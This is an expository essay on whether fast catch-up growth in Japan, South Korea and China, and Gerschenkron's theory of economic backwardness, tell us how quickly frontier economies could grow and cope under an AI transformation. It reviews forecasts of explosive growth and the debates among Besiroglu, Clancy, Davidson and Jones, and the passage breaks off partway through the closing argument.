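# Catch-up growth and frontier change as evidence about an AI transformation

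## What catch-up growth is and why it enters arguments about AI

Catch-up growth is the growth of a poorer economy that adopts technologies and institutions already used in richer ones. Japan after 1868, South Korea after 1960 and China after 1978 are the standard cases. All three changed from mostly rural societies into industrial ones within a few generations, when other countries already had working railways, steel mills, central banks and public schools they could study.

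Economists use "frontier" to mean the country, or group of countries, with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person at a given time. Britain was at the frontier for much of the nineteenth century. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) follows the usual practice of using American figures to represent the frontier since 1870.

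If AI changes economies as deeply as some people expect, the change will probably begin in countries at the frontier. That would make it a frontier transformation, meaning deep economic and social change in countries that have no others ahead of them to show how it turns out. But much of the historical evidence about the speed of change comes from latecomers, which are countries that industrialised after others. People who want to know how fast a society can change tend to look at latecomers first because they have the fastest sustained growth on record.

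### What a latecomer can copy

A template is a working example elsewhere of the technology, institutions or end state that a society is moving towards. Japan found an early one in French silk reeling. After the country reopened to trade in the middle of the nineteenth century, silkworm eggs and raw silk soon made up more than 80% of its exports, and the Meiji government, established in 1868, wanted to produce reeled thread in bulk. According to the Government of Japan's *Tomioka Silk Mill* (2020), officials brought in reeling machines and expertise from France and built a state-run model mill at Tomioka in 1872. French technicians guided the Japanese tile-makers who baked the bricks, the iron-framed windows came from France, and the site had houses for the foreign staff. The government wanted other Japanese to copy the mill, and Japan's land and transport ministry, MLIT, counts twenty-six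 more machine-reeling factories built on the Tomioka model between 1873 and 1879. Because France already had the technology, Japan did not have to invent steam-powered reeling or find out whether such a factory could work.

Countries copied institutions in much the same way. Matsukata Masayoshi, the leading figure in Japanese financial policy at the time, was in Paris in 1878 and intended to study the Bank of France. Léon Say, the French finance minister, recommended that he study the National Bank of Belgium instead, because it had been founded only in 1850 and Say thought its organisation was unrivalled. Matsukata left an aide, Katō Wataru, in Brussels to study the bank. Katō stayed three years, played a large part in Japan's discussions about a central bank when he returned, and became head of the banking department when the Bank of Japan was founded in 1882. The historian Michael Schiltz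 tells this story in a preprint, *The Banque Nationale de Belgique as Model for the Bank of Japan*. In the published article, *An 'ideal bank of issue'* (2006), Schiltz adds that Japanese officials copied meticulously, yet Japanese and Belgian finance still developed quite differently. Having a model saved Matsukata from designing a central bank from scratch, but it did not determine what kind of financial system Japan would have thirty years later.

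A template can also be a picture of where a country is heading. According to *The Growth Report* (Commission on Growth and Development, 2008), Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy after 1978, was reportedly much affected by his first sight of Singapore and New York. The Commission was a panel of policymakers, business leaders and economists, most of them from developing countries. Politicians have no similar picture of an AI transformation, because there is not yet a country transformed by AI for them to visit.

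### How fast catch-up growth is

Income per person at the frontier has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives that figure for 150 years of American growth, and Davidson gives it for the frontier since 1900. The Great Depression is the only large departure from the American trend, but Davidson notes that growth in England and Western Europe has been less regular.

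Some latecomers have grown much faster than 2% a year. The Commission looked for economies that had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years or more since 1950, and found thirteen, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China, Botswana and Brazil. It judged that sustained growth at that pace was impossible before 1950, when the world economy was less open. Only six of the thirteen kept growing until they reached high incomes; Brazil's fast growth faded around 1980. Most poor countries could in principle have borrowed the same foreign technology, so having technology to copy cannot have been enough.

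The East Asian economies grew at about 9% a year for long stretches, a little below the 10% or "double-digit" rates people often cite. By Kim and Lau's figures, as given in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, total output grew by an average of 8.6% a year in South Korea from 1960 to 1990, 8.7% in Taiwan from 1953 and 8.9% in Singapore from 1964, against 3.1% in the United States from 1948. China has sustained this rate the longest. The World Bank reports average growth of over 9% a year since 1978, and China's State Council reports 8.9% for 1979 to 2023. Werker (2012) searched for eight-year periods in which growth averaged at least 10%. China met that threshold throughout its development and Botswana for a long time. Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong met it briefly near the start of their rapid growth, and South Korea never did.

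These figures all measure total output, which grew partly because populations grew. For income per person between 1965 and 1990, *East Asian Experience and Endogenous Growth Theory* gives annual growth rates of 8.1% for Taiwan, 7.1% for South Korea, 6.5% for Singapore and 6.2% for Hong Kong. Per person, then, the fastest latecomers grew three to four times as fast as the frontier. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculated that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than their parents had been in 1960; outside Asia the corresponding figure was 72%.

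Doubling times are easier to picture than annual rates. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer, but at 30% it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6. The last two rows of the table show rates that some forecasters think AI could bring.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) | Where the rate comes from |
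|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | Income per person at the frontier |
| 7% | 10 years | 2.0 | The Commission's threshold for its thirteen economies |
| 9% | 8 years | 2.4 | Total output in China since 1978 |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 | Total output in the fastest East Asian spells |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | Lower forecasts of explosive growth from AI |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | The usual threshold for explosive growth |

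An economy that grows 10% a year for ten years ends up a little over two and a half times its original size, while one that grows 30% a year ends up almost fourteen times as large. Even the fastest catch-up growth on record is far slower than the growth in the boldest forecasts for AI.

### What people expect of AI

An AI transformation, in the strong sense, starts when machines can do most of the work that people do now. Jones asks what would follow if AI could perform every cognitive task and AI with advanced robots could perform every physical one. Such machines might matter more for growth than earlier inventions did because they could do research as well as production, and because firms can build machines much faster than families can raise workers. Davidson describes the result as a loop in which new ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce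 more ideas. In late 2026 people still do most of the world's work, although the leading AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year, half a point above the typical medium-run forecast. When the experts were asked to assume "rapid" AI progress, their forecast rose to around 4%. In that scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, AI outperforms all software engineers, acts at the level of highly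 competent chief executives and controls robots able to do every task in an autonomous factory. Economists gave the scenario, on average, a 14% chance of being the closest match to the world of 2030.

Forecasts of explosive growth, about ten times faster than today's, are at the other end. Davidson defines this as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and considers it plausible but far from certain by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count a year as explosive only if world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes rebounds from disasters. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

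Besiroglu also argued for explosive growth in a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, published as *The Great Inflection?* Besiroglu thought explosive growth was 65% likely if AI could do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20%. Clancy calculated that if income per person grew by 20% a year for ten years, the world would make as much progress as in about 90 years at the usual 2%, roughly the change from covered wagons to rockets. The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly describe a century of progress in a decade.

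Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and much less about how quickly AI would advance. Nobody has observed an economy with AI that capable, which is largely why people on both sides turn to history.

### Speed and coping

People draw two separate inferences from catch-up growth, one of which concerns speed. Besiroglu argued that because some economies have grown several times faster than the frontier, nobody should start by giving a great acceleration very low odds. He listed South Korea among the double-digit growers, but Werker's figures do not support that as a sustained rate. Clancy granted that the record leaves some chance of such fast growth happening again, but pointed out that economists do not usually credit the Asian booms to a sudden influx of intelligence.

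The other inference is that people in other societies could perhaps live through change as fast as South Korea's, or faster. Average income there rose sevenfold in thirty years, and South Koreans came out of it with a functioning country.

Someone can accept either inference and reject the other. An economy might be physically able to grow by 20% a year while its courts, schools and pension funds fell far behind. Coping can also be hard when growth is moderate. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, growth reaches only about 4%, yet labour force participation in the United States falls from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the experts attribute around 10 million of the lost jobs to AI.

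A society copes with fast change if it keeps most people's living conditions from falling, corrects harms before they become permanent, and avoids political collapse or mass violence. Growth figures alone cannot show whether a country has done any of these things, since average income can rise while most people's living conditions fall. But widening inequality is not in itself a failure to cope. The Commission thought it natural in the early stages of growth and observed that poverty can fall at the same time.

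Permanence is harder to judge. Children who go hungry in the womb or in infancy can suffer damage to their mental abilities that later prosperity doesn't undo. Damage from foul air and water is less clearly permanent. The Commission called early neglect of the environment extremely expensive to fix, which suggests that a rich enough country can still fix much of it. On political breakdown, the Commission warned that unchecked inequality could lead to protest and even violent conflict. A country can pass all three tests without being free, and several of the fast-growing economies had a single ruling party that could expect to stay in power for decades.

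People arguing about AI interpret this history in four ways. Some treat fast catch-up growth as a precedent and say a rapid AI transformation should not seem outlandish, because societies have already survived growth at several times the frontier rate. Others follow the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron and answer that latecomers grew fast because other countries had gone first, an advantage the leading countries would lack. A third group objects that latecomers had to work out a good deal for themselves instead of simply copying, and that their rapid growth often did serious harm. A fourth group thinks the lack of an example to copy matters less than it seems, because AI growth would largely repeat known methods on a larger scale, with many more machines doing work that people already know how to do.

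## The view that fast catch-up growth is a precedent for AI

People who treat catch-up growth as a precedent usually draw only a modest conclusion from it. In the 2023 debate, Clancy doubted that economic models could be trusted so far outside historical experience, and Besiroglu replied that fast growth was not that far outside it. Besiroglu cited the double-digit booms in East Asia and added that agrarian societies had probably grown much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, and industrial societies much faster again. Besiroglu concluded that people should judge the case for 20% growth on its merits instead of ignoring it until somebody produces a watertight model.

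A prior is the probability a person gives to something before hearing the specific arguments, and a very low prior is hard to shift. Suppose two people hear the same argument for explosive growth, and both think they would be ten times more likely to hear an argument that good if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. The person who started at 0.1% ends up at about 1%, and the person who started at 10% ends up at about 53%. East Asia's growth is relevant to the prior. If the first person started so low because they believed economies cannot grow much faster than 2% or 3% a year, Taiwan and South Korea show that this belief is wrong.

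The catch-up precedent does not show that AI will speed up growth, and Besiroglu's 65% odds came mainly from growth models. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu thought any odds from 25% to 75% would strike a fair balance, a range that still excluded Clancy's 10% to 20%.

### Growth without an influx of intelligence

Clancy objected that no influx of intelligence drove the Asian booms. If so, electricity, industrial chemistry and computers may be closer comparisons for AI, because they were powerful new technologies in an economy already at the frontier. Each transformed the material world, but Clancy pointed out that their effects don't show up on a chart of American growth, which stayed near 2% throughout.

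Clancy sketched a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to explain how so much automation could leave growth unchanged. In the model, inventors must complete every one of a very large number of different tasks. Each year every task needs 1% more hours, because the easier discoveries have already been made. Machines also automate 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Even if machines did half the tasks instantly, progress would only double in speed, since people would still have to do the other half. Growth explodes in this model only if automation goes much faster than 1% a year or machines take over every task.

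Besiroglu replied that AI could meet either condition. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and firms had to make expensive changes to accommodate them. An AI able to do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once, and its owners could add more of it just by buying more computers. Besiroglu estimated that output could rise ten or a hundred times even if AI could not do a quarter of all tasks, which would mean explosive growth if it happened within a few decades. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" instead. Crops take a season to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and builders need planning permission. Besiroglu thought researchers could avoid much of the waiting by running experiments in parallel, for instance by launching dozens of rocket designs at about the same time. Clancy found this too speculative to rely on.

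By this stage neither of their arguments depended on East Asia. Clancy's examples come from the frontier, but they all concern machines that did only some of people's work. They are good evidence about AI if it also automates only part of that work, and much weaker evidence if it can do nearly everything. We can't tell from South Korea's history which kind of AI we will get.

### How fast a country can build

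Catch-up growth is more direct evidence about a narrower question, how quickly people can build factories, power stations and roads. Even if AI could do all human work, construction might limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that China's growth reached about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in single years. They argue that the world would only have to double China's best annual rate to reach 30%, and would have AI to help with the building. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu added that the pace of building roads and offices had not limited growth in the fast-growing Asian economies. Besiroglu also mentioned Chinese electric-car production, which had grown by 100% a year or more, and the supply of AI chips for data centres, which had at least doubled each year for a couple of years.

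Total output is the right measure here, so it is fair to use the higher Chinese figures. The comparison with a single good year is more doubtful. Erdil and Besiroglu count one year of 30% growth as explosive, but in the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu required ten times the usual rate for at least a decade, or about 20% a year. China's sustained 10% is half of that. An industry can double in a year by drawing steel, engineers and electricity away from other industries, but an entire economy cannot.

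Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that growth rates rose about thirtyfold after farming began, but stopped rising when population growth slowed. If such obstacles turn up about once in every thirtyfold rise, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of meeting another before growth rates rise another tenfold. They put the real chance well below 40%, partly because land and energy look plentiful. For example, people have built on only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land. But they accept that growth might speed up for a while and stall before it reached 30% a year.

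In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu whether China's last fifty years of growth were in principle the same as growth from AI. Erdil thought they were only partly alike. China had accumulated an enormous amount of capital, adopted new technology and probably improved its people's skills, but its workforce had not multiplied, whereas AI would multiply both workers and machines. Besiroglu said that scaling up both would make growth much faster. Erdil still recommended looking at China around 2000 to get a concrete sense of 30% growth, though he noted that China's growth was slower than what he and Besiroglu forecast. Used this way, the example of China helps people imagine explosive growth but isn't evidence that it will happen.

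### Multiplying growth rates or adding to them

Davidson had made a related argument in 2021 from a much longer stretch of history. By the estimates Davidson used, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold rise would take it to 30%. Davidson argued that people who do not understand why growth sped up before should not rule out that it will do so again, but did not treat this as a forecast.

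The economist Benjamin Jones, one of the three people who developed the model Clancy described, reviewed the study and found 30% growth very unlikely. (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, quoted earlier, is by Charles Jones.) Benjamin Jones first objected to the ratios. A rise from 0.3% to 3% is tenfold, but if early growth was 0.03% the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero the ratio is infinite, which nobody would take to mean that infinite growth is possible. The record firmly supports the claim that growth can rise by about three percentage points, but no one has ever seen it rise by thirty.

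Davidson agreed that the ratio was fragile and relied on it less as a result, but replied with a story about two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so it could rise tenfold again. The other says that such ratios are unreliable, that history only shows growth rising by about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% would be crazy because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted while world output doubled several times, to stop people from picking whichever ancient rate suits them.

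The story is a good answer to anyone who rejects 30% growth only because it sounds absurd. It is weaker evidence that 30% growth will happen, because Davidson chose the year 1600 knowing what came next. An economist who used the same argument in 1925 to predict a tenfold increase in the growth rate would have been wrong for the next hundred years.

The same question about ratios and points applies to China. Going from 15% to 30% annual growth is a doubling, but it also means adding fifteen points to the best single years of one of the fastest-growing large economies in history. Which comparison is right depends on what sets the growth rate, so people need a theory of growth to say what the historical precedent is. If growth feeds on itself, because output funds more AI and AI produces more output, it makes sense to think in ratios. If slow tasks limit growth, there is no reason to expect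 the rate to multiply again.

Jones also calculated that at 30% growth, income per person would double roughly every two and a half years and be about 1,000 times higher after 25 years. American income today is about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving, so those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all human history. Davidson thought this overstated the case, because for most of history better technology had fed more people without making them richer. Davidson preferred to say that ten years at 30% would match the growth of about the last hundred years. Jones accepted the point and said that a single decade of such growth was more plausible than a lasting change.

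Jones's third objection was about how quickly new technology can replace old. Airports, airlines and trained pilots replaced stables and coach drivers over several generations. If productivity doubled every two and a half years, firms would have to scrap nearly new equipment, and the people who owned it or had trained to use it would try to stop them. Jones noted that politicians already struggle with displaced workers at ordinary rates of growth. Davidson granted that this could delay explosive growth significantly but doubted that it could prevent it for good, because a region that allowed the use of AI would outgrow the others until they copied it or its economy came to dominate the world's.

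Catch-up growth came up only when Davidson suggested that AI might raise everyone to the living standards of today's rich. Jones called that a very different kind of case. Most of the world's people live in countries that have not managed to make full use of existing technology, and economists usually blame weak property rights, corruption and conflict. Jones had seen no argument that AI would fix these problems. On this view, the East Asian economies are exceptions, and countries usually adopt better technology slowly even when it is available.

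Both men have since moved away from historical ratios. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues base their argument on two feedback loops. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth heads towards infinity within six years.

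Bottlenecks were Benjamin Jones's main reason for doubt in the review, and they remain central to the later work, in a form that researchers can now measure. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. If AI gets 1% better at the tasks it already does, and machines account for a fifth of research spending, progress speeds up by only about 0.2%. That fifth also shrinks as the machines improve, because more of the budget goes to people doing what machines cannot. AI has to take over more tasks to escape this limit. The two economists now disagree about quantities that surveys of laboratories could help settle, so the old argument over precedent matters less than it did in 2021.

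### Living through a century in thirty years

The precedent can also be used to argue that people could cope with rapid growth. Someone who started work in South Korea at twenty in 1960 had seen average income rise more than sevenfold by the age of fifty, by Sarel's figures. At the frontier's usual 2% a year, that much growth takes about a hundred years. *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) finds that China closely followed the path of the earlier East Asian booms, and that its income per person grew more than tenfold relative to America's between 1978 and 2023. American incomes roughly doubled over the same period, so average income in China must have risen about twentyfold or more within a long working life.

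Order mostly held during these booms. Soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980 and in Beijing in 1989, and the booms did other serious harm, but Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China all avoided civil war while they were growing fast. These cases are evidence against the claim that a society must break down when it changes several times faster than the leading countries do.

These countries are a sample biased toward success, though. The Commission on Growth and Development listed only economies that had sustained 7% growth for at least 25 years, which excluded any country whose boom ended in political collapse after ten. The cases show that a society can cope with such growth, but they are much weaker evidence of how often one would.

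They also cover only part of the range of speeds that forecasters have in mind for AI. The two can be compared by converting a decade of faster growth into years of ordinary frontier growth at 2%. If income per person grows at an annual rate *g*, a decade equals 10 × ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.02) ordinary years. That is 39 years at 8% growth and 92 at 20%, close to Clancy's rounder figure of 90.

| Annual growth in income per person | Years of progress at 2% in one decade | Where the rate comes from |
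|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | 30 | Hong Kong, 1965–1990 |
| 7.1% | 35 | South Korea, 1965–1990 |
| 8.1% | 39 | Taiwan, 1965–1990 |
| 15% | 71 | China's best single years (total output), if they had lasted a decade |
| 20% | 92 | Clancy's reading of explosive growth |
| 22% | 100 | The rate needed for a century in a decade |
| 30% | 132 | The usual threshold for explosive growth |

Taiwan made about 39 years' worth of progress in each decade, which is well short of a century's worth, and it may have had an easier task than a country at the frontier. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once the AI total rivals the human one, they expect research to speed up enough for a hundred years of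 technological progress in less than ten. Incomes might lag behind technology, but if they kept pace, they would grow by at least 22% a year, almost three times Taiwan's rate.

The precedent is much better for milder forecasts. The 4% growth that experts expect if AI advances rapidly would bring at most about 20 years of progress in a decade, and several East Asian societies have lived through considerably faster change. Their experience gives some reason to think that a country could withstand the pace of growth alone. It is less reassuring about the job losses that the same experts expect, because the Asian booms created work for people leaving farming.

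South Koreans went through about as much growth as MacAskill and Moorhouse's century would bring, but over about thirty years rather than ten, and the extra time probably helped. If people work for about forty years, roughly three-quarters of a workforce retires in thirty years, and schools can prepare young people for the new jobs. In ten years only about a quarter retires, so most of the adjustment would fall on people in mid-career who have already trained for something else.

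## The view that latecomers moved fast because others had gone first

South Koreans could fit a century's worth of growth into thirty years partly because people in other countries had already worked out how to make steel, ships and fertiliser. Alexander Gerschenkron, who taught at Harvard, built a theory of industrialisation on advantages of this kind. He published it in a 1952 essay and developed it in a book of essays with the same title, *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962).

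### Tension and the great spurt

"Backward" was the ordinary word at the time for a country that lagged behind the leaders. Gerschenkron never tied it to one statistic. According to *Patterns of European Industrialisation* (Sylla and Toniolo, 1992), he looked at savings, literacy, patents, infrastructure and even ideology, and told his students that any knowledgeable economic historian could rank the countries of Europe. Backwardness increased from the north-west of the continent to the east and south-east. Later estimates of income per person around 1850 give much the same order.

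Gerschenkron used the word "tension" for the gap between a backward country's actual condition and what it could achieve with existing technology. The gap widens as the leading countries advance, and it has political effects. Fishlow (2003), in a review essay on Gerschenkron's book, describes people who see what development has achieved elsewhere while their own country stagnates, and who start to build new institutions as a result.

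The gap also creates the advantages of backwardness. A latecomer can draw on a large backlog of other people's inventions. *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* (Lin, 2016) adds that a latecomer can install the newest machines without resistance, because few of its people make their living from the old ones. Richer countries can also sell it equipment and lend it engineers and skilled workers.

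But a backward country is also short of capital and skilled labour, and many of its rulers stand to lose from industrialisation. Investments also depend on one another (a railway needs coal, and a coal mine needs a railway), so a small start may achieve nothing. Gerschenkron therefore expected a long delay followed by a "great spurt", in which many industries grew quickly at once.

He used "great spurt" to mean a jump in the growth of manufacturing and mining that continued even through an international recession, not a jump in national income. The difference matters when comparing great spurts with forecasts about AI. If industry makes up a fifth of an economy and grows by 8% a year, it adds only 1.6 percentage points to national growth.

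Gerschenkron also explained why poor countries so often built large, modern plants, although cheap labour might seem to favour simple ones. Reliable factory workers were scarce even where peasants were plentiful, so it made sense to buy machines that needed few workers. Borrowing the newest technology also offered latecomers the largest gains.

At the end of the book he gathered his findings into six propositions. The more backward a country was when it began to industrialise,

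1. the more suddenly its industry took off, and the faster manufacturing grew;
2. the bigger its factories and firms were;
3. the more it concentrated on producer goods, such as steel and machinery, at the expense of consumer goods, such as cloth;
4. the more it held down its people's consumption;
5. the more it relied on special institutions to raise capital for new industries and direct them, and the more coercive those institutions were;
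6. the less its farmers contributed by raising their productivity and buying industrial goods.

These tendencies reinforce each other. Steelworks need a lot of capital, and poor people save little, so somebody has to make them consume less. Peasants forced to consume less buy few factory goods, so industrial firms sell mostly to one another or to the state. Sylla and Toniolo add a seventh proposition, that backward countries needed stronger ideologies to start industrialising. Gerschenkron's examples were Saint-Simon's socialism in France, nationalism in Germany and Marxism in 1890s Russia.

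### Substitutes for what was missing

Economists in the 1950s commonly thought that a country had to meet prerequisites before it could industrialise. Walt Rostow, the best-known of them, described stages that every economy passed through. Marx had earlier proposed one prerequisite, the "original accumulation" of capital, which in England involved driving peasants off the land. Gerschenkron thought that latecomers could industrialise without these prerequisites if they found substitutes.

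Capital is the main example. English factory owners could start small and grow by reinvesting their profits, because early machines were cheap and the country was already fairly rich. German industrialists in the mid-nineteenth century needed far more money at once. Large banks made them long-term loans and helped run their firms, which made up for a shortage of experienced entrepreneurs. Gerschenkron argued that capital in Russia was so scarce, and business so widely distrusted, that no bank could have done this and the state had to raise the money through taxes.

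Gerschenkron expected each substitute to give way as a country caught up. German industry eventually outgrew its dependence on the banks. He expected Russian industry to go through an extra stage, depending first on the state and then on the banks before its firms became independent. Udaka (1964), in a review of the book for *The Developing Economies*, summarises how Gerschenkron applied this to Russian history. The government led the boom of the 1890s, mostly by building railways, and the peasants bore the cost. Between the 1905 revolution and the First World War, the banks took over, the pressure on the peasants eased and conditions improved somewhat for workers. Gerschenkron thought Russian industry was by then developing along German lines.

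Because of these substitutes, "copying" is a poor description of the theory. Marx had written that the more industrialised country shows the less developed one "a picture of the latter's future". Gerschenkron called this a half-truth. Germany had broadly followed England's road, but a country's backwardness was itself likely to make its development fundamentally different. England had industrialised with no earlier industrial country to borrow from, and once it had done so, every later country faced a different task.

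Marx may have been less rigid than the phrase suggests. Udaka points out that in letters of 1877 and 1881 Marx rejected turning his account of Western Europe into a law for all nations. That point limits how much a template can help a country. The Germans could learn from Britain what a modern ironworks looked like, but not how to pay for one in a country with little capital.

### Veblen on borrowed machines

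The American economist and social critic Thorstein Veblen had made an earlier case for the advantages of borrowing in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). He wanted to explain why German industry had surged in the late nineteenth century just as Britain was starting to lose its lead. He compared the cultural development of the English-speaking and German-speaking peoples and asked how the differences had affected their economies and societies.

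Veblen argued that the Germans took over British machines without the habits that had grown up around them. The British had spent generations adapting their customs, trade practices and equipment to early machine industry, which made later improvements harder. In Veblen's example, British railway companies kept using small goods wagons because their tracks, stations and loading equipment all suited that size, so nobody could change one part without changing the rest. The Germans could start with the later design. Veblen called the British handicap a penalty for taking the lead.

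Gerschenkron credited Veblen with stressing borrowed technology, but Veblen was more worried about whether political change came with it. British political habits had changed along with British industry. Germany acquired the industry within a few decades by borrowing, so its economy changed much faster than its politics, and it kept a dynastic, military state that belonged to an earlier age. Veblen thought this made the country formidable and dangerous, and he expected machine industry to undermine the old order there as well in time.

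Veblen's penalty is a reason to expect AI to bring slower change at the frontier, where firms have the most old equipment and professions have the most settled rules. Benjamin Jones similarly objects that very fast growth would require people to scrap nearly new machines and skills. A poor country with few hospitals might find it easier to organise medicine around AI than a rich one with a large medical profession, although somebody would still have to develop the AI.

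### How the theory has fared

Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, ran the first statistical test, which covered the propositions on manufacturing growth, producer goods and agriculture. Some of the results fit the theory. Danish manufacturing, for instance, grew faster after 1870 than French or German manufacturing had during their spurts. The results on producer goods fit less well. The later a country's spurt, the larger the share of producer goods in its manufacturing when the spurt began, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Barsby concluded that later countries had absorbed modern technology gradually beforehand. If so, they took longer to borrow it than their years of rapid growth suggest.

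*Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization* (Good, 1973) tests Gerschenkron's view that banks mattered most in moderately backward countries such as Germany, and less both in England, which did not need them, and in Russia, where the state filled their role. Good compared the assets of commercial and investment banks with national output in eight countries, at the start of each country's industrial spurt and twenty years later.

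| Country | Start of spurt | Annual growth of bank assets as a share of output | Share at the start | Share twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1783 | 2.4% | 18% | 30% |
| France | 1829 | 2.0% | 6% | 9% |
| Belgium | 1833 | 4.8% | 6% | 16% |
| Germany | 1850 | 6.3% | 5% | 16% |
| Denmark | 1870 | 1.1% | 30% | 37% |
| Sweden | 1880 | 2.0% | 49% | 74% |
| Russia | 1884 | 1.3% | 18% | 23% |
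| Italy | 1896 | 2.5% | 22% | 35% |

The growth rates mostly support Gerschenkron, since banking expanded fastest in Germany and Belgium. But after twenty years of this growth, German banks were still small relative to the economy, and smaller than Russia's. Good believed that banking had spread gradually across Europe whether or not a country was industrialising, and that Germany's banks may have been catching up with the demands of its factories. Gerschenkron's theory could still hold if what mattered was the advice and direction German bankers gave to firms, which the size of their balance sheets cannot measure.

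Good also used the date of the spurt to decide how backward a country was. This puts Denmark and Sweden in the same class as Russia, although Scandinavians were far more literate and Gerschenkron counted literacy when judging backwardness. The prediction about size fails even without these two countries, because Russia and Italy still come out ahead of Germany.

Historians of individual countries have been more critical of the theory. Kiesling (1996), reviewing Sylla and Toniolo's edited volume, reports that German-style banks may not have helped Italian industry much, that evidence from Austria-Hungary did not confirm the thesis, and that newer research on Russia was highly inconsistent with Gerschenkron's account. Richard Tilly, writing on Germany, complained that the theory did not explain why states behaved as they did. The chapter on Britain gave the theory more support. Crafts, Leybourne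 and Mills found that industrial growth accelerated more slowly and over a longer period in Britain than on the continent, as one would expect of a country with nobody to borrow from.

Critics cited railway investment in France and Russia as a sign that these countries were more advanced than Gerschenkron had thought. Kiesling was not persuaded, because governments had supplied much of the capital and Gerschenkron regarded state finance as a mark of backwardness. The reply is fair, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. If state finance counts as proof that a country was backward, nobody can refute the claim that backward countries relied on state finance.

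The broadest test is *European Patterns of Development in Historical Perspective* (Prados de la Escosura, 2007), which covers eighteen European countries between 1850 and 1990. It estimates what a typical economy looked like at a given income per person, both before 1914 and over the whole period. Few countries reached $4,000 (in 1990 prices) before 1914, and those that did were early starters. At that income, the typical economy before 1914 invested 13.3% of its output and devoted 79.4% to private consumption, compared with 16.5% and 72.5% over the whole period. Countries that reached the same income later therefore invested more and consumed less, as Gerschenkron had said. Their farm workers also lagged further behind other workers in productivity. The paper concludes that the evidence does not reject Gerschenkron's patterns.

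This is a mild endorsement. The test shows how the make-up of an economy changed as incomes rose, but not how many years the change took, which is the question that matters most for AI. Comparing periods also mixes the effects of starting late with everything else that changed in the twentieth century, such as the growth of public schools and health services. Prados de la Escosura also left out the investment banks and did not properly test the role of the state.

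Most of the tests, like the theory itself, are limited by their focus on countries that did industrialise. Gerschenkron described what a spurt looks like once it starts but said less about which countries would have one. Lin shows that between 1950 and 2008, income per person rose from 9% of the American level to 63% in South Korea, and from 10% to 67% in Taiwan. Yet the share of countries with a tenth of American income or less stayed near 40%, and more than a dozen countries lost substantial ground. Many of the governments that failed had tried something close to Gerschenkron's substitutes, raising capital by decree for large, heavy industries and protecting them from imports. According to Lin, the usual result was a burst of investment-led growth, then long stagnation and frequent crises.

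The claims about speed and heavy investment have therefore held up better than the claims about banks, and Gerschenkron's history of Russia has held up worst. Economic historians still use his approach. In a later essay, *Austria-Hungary*, Good judged that much of the research inspired by the approach was highly critical but that no alternative had replaced it.

### The argument against using these cases for AI

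Gerschenkron died in 1978 and wrote about the industrialisation of Europe, so anyone who applies his theory to AI has to add to it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Latecomers changed fast largely because other countries had already developed the technology they adopted.
2. They came through the change largely because those countries had also given them a template to follow.
3. The leading countries in an AI transformation will have no template.
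4. A past case is good evidence about a new one only if the causes of the outcome are present in both.
5. Therefore the record of the latecomers tells us little about how fast the leading countries could change with AI, or how well they would cope.

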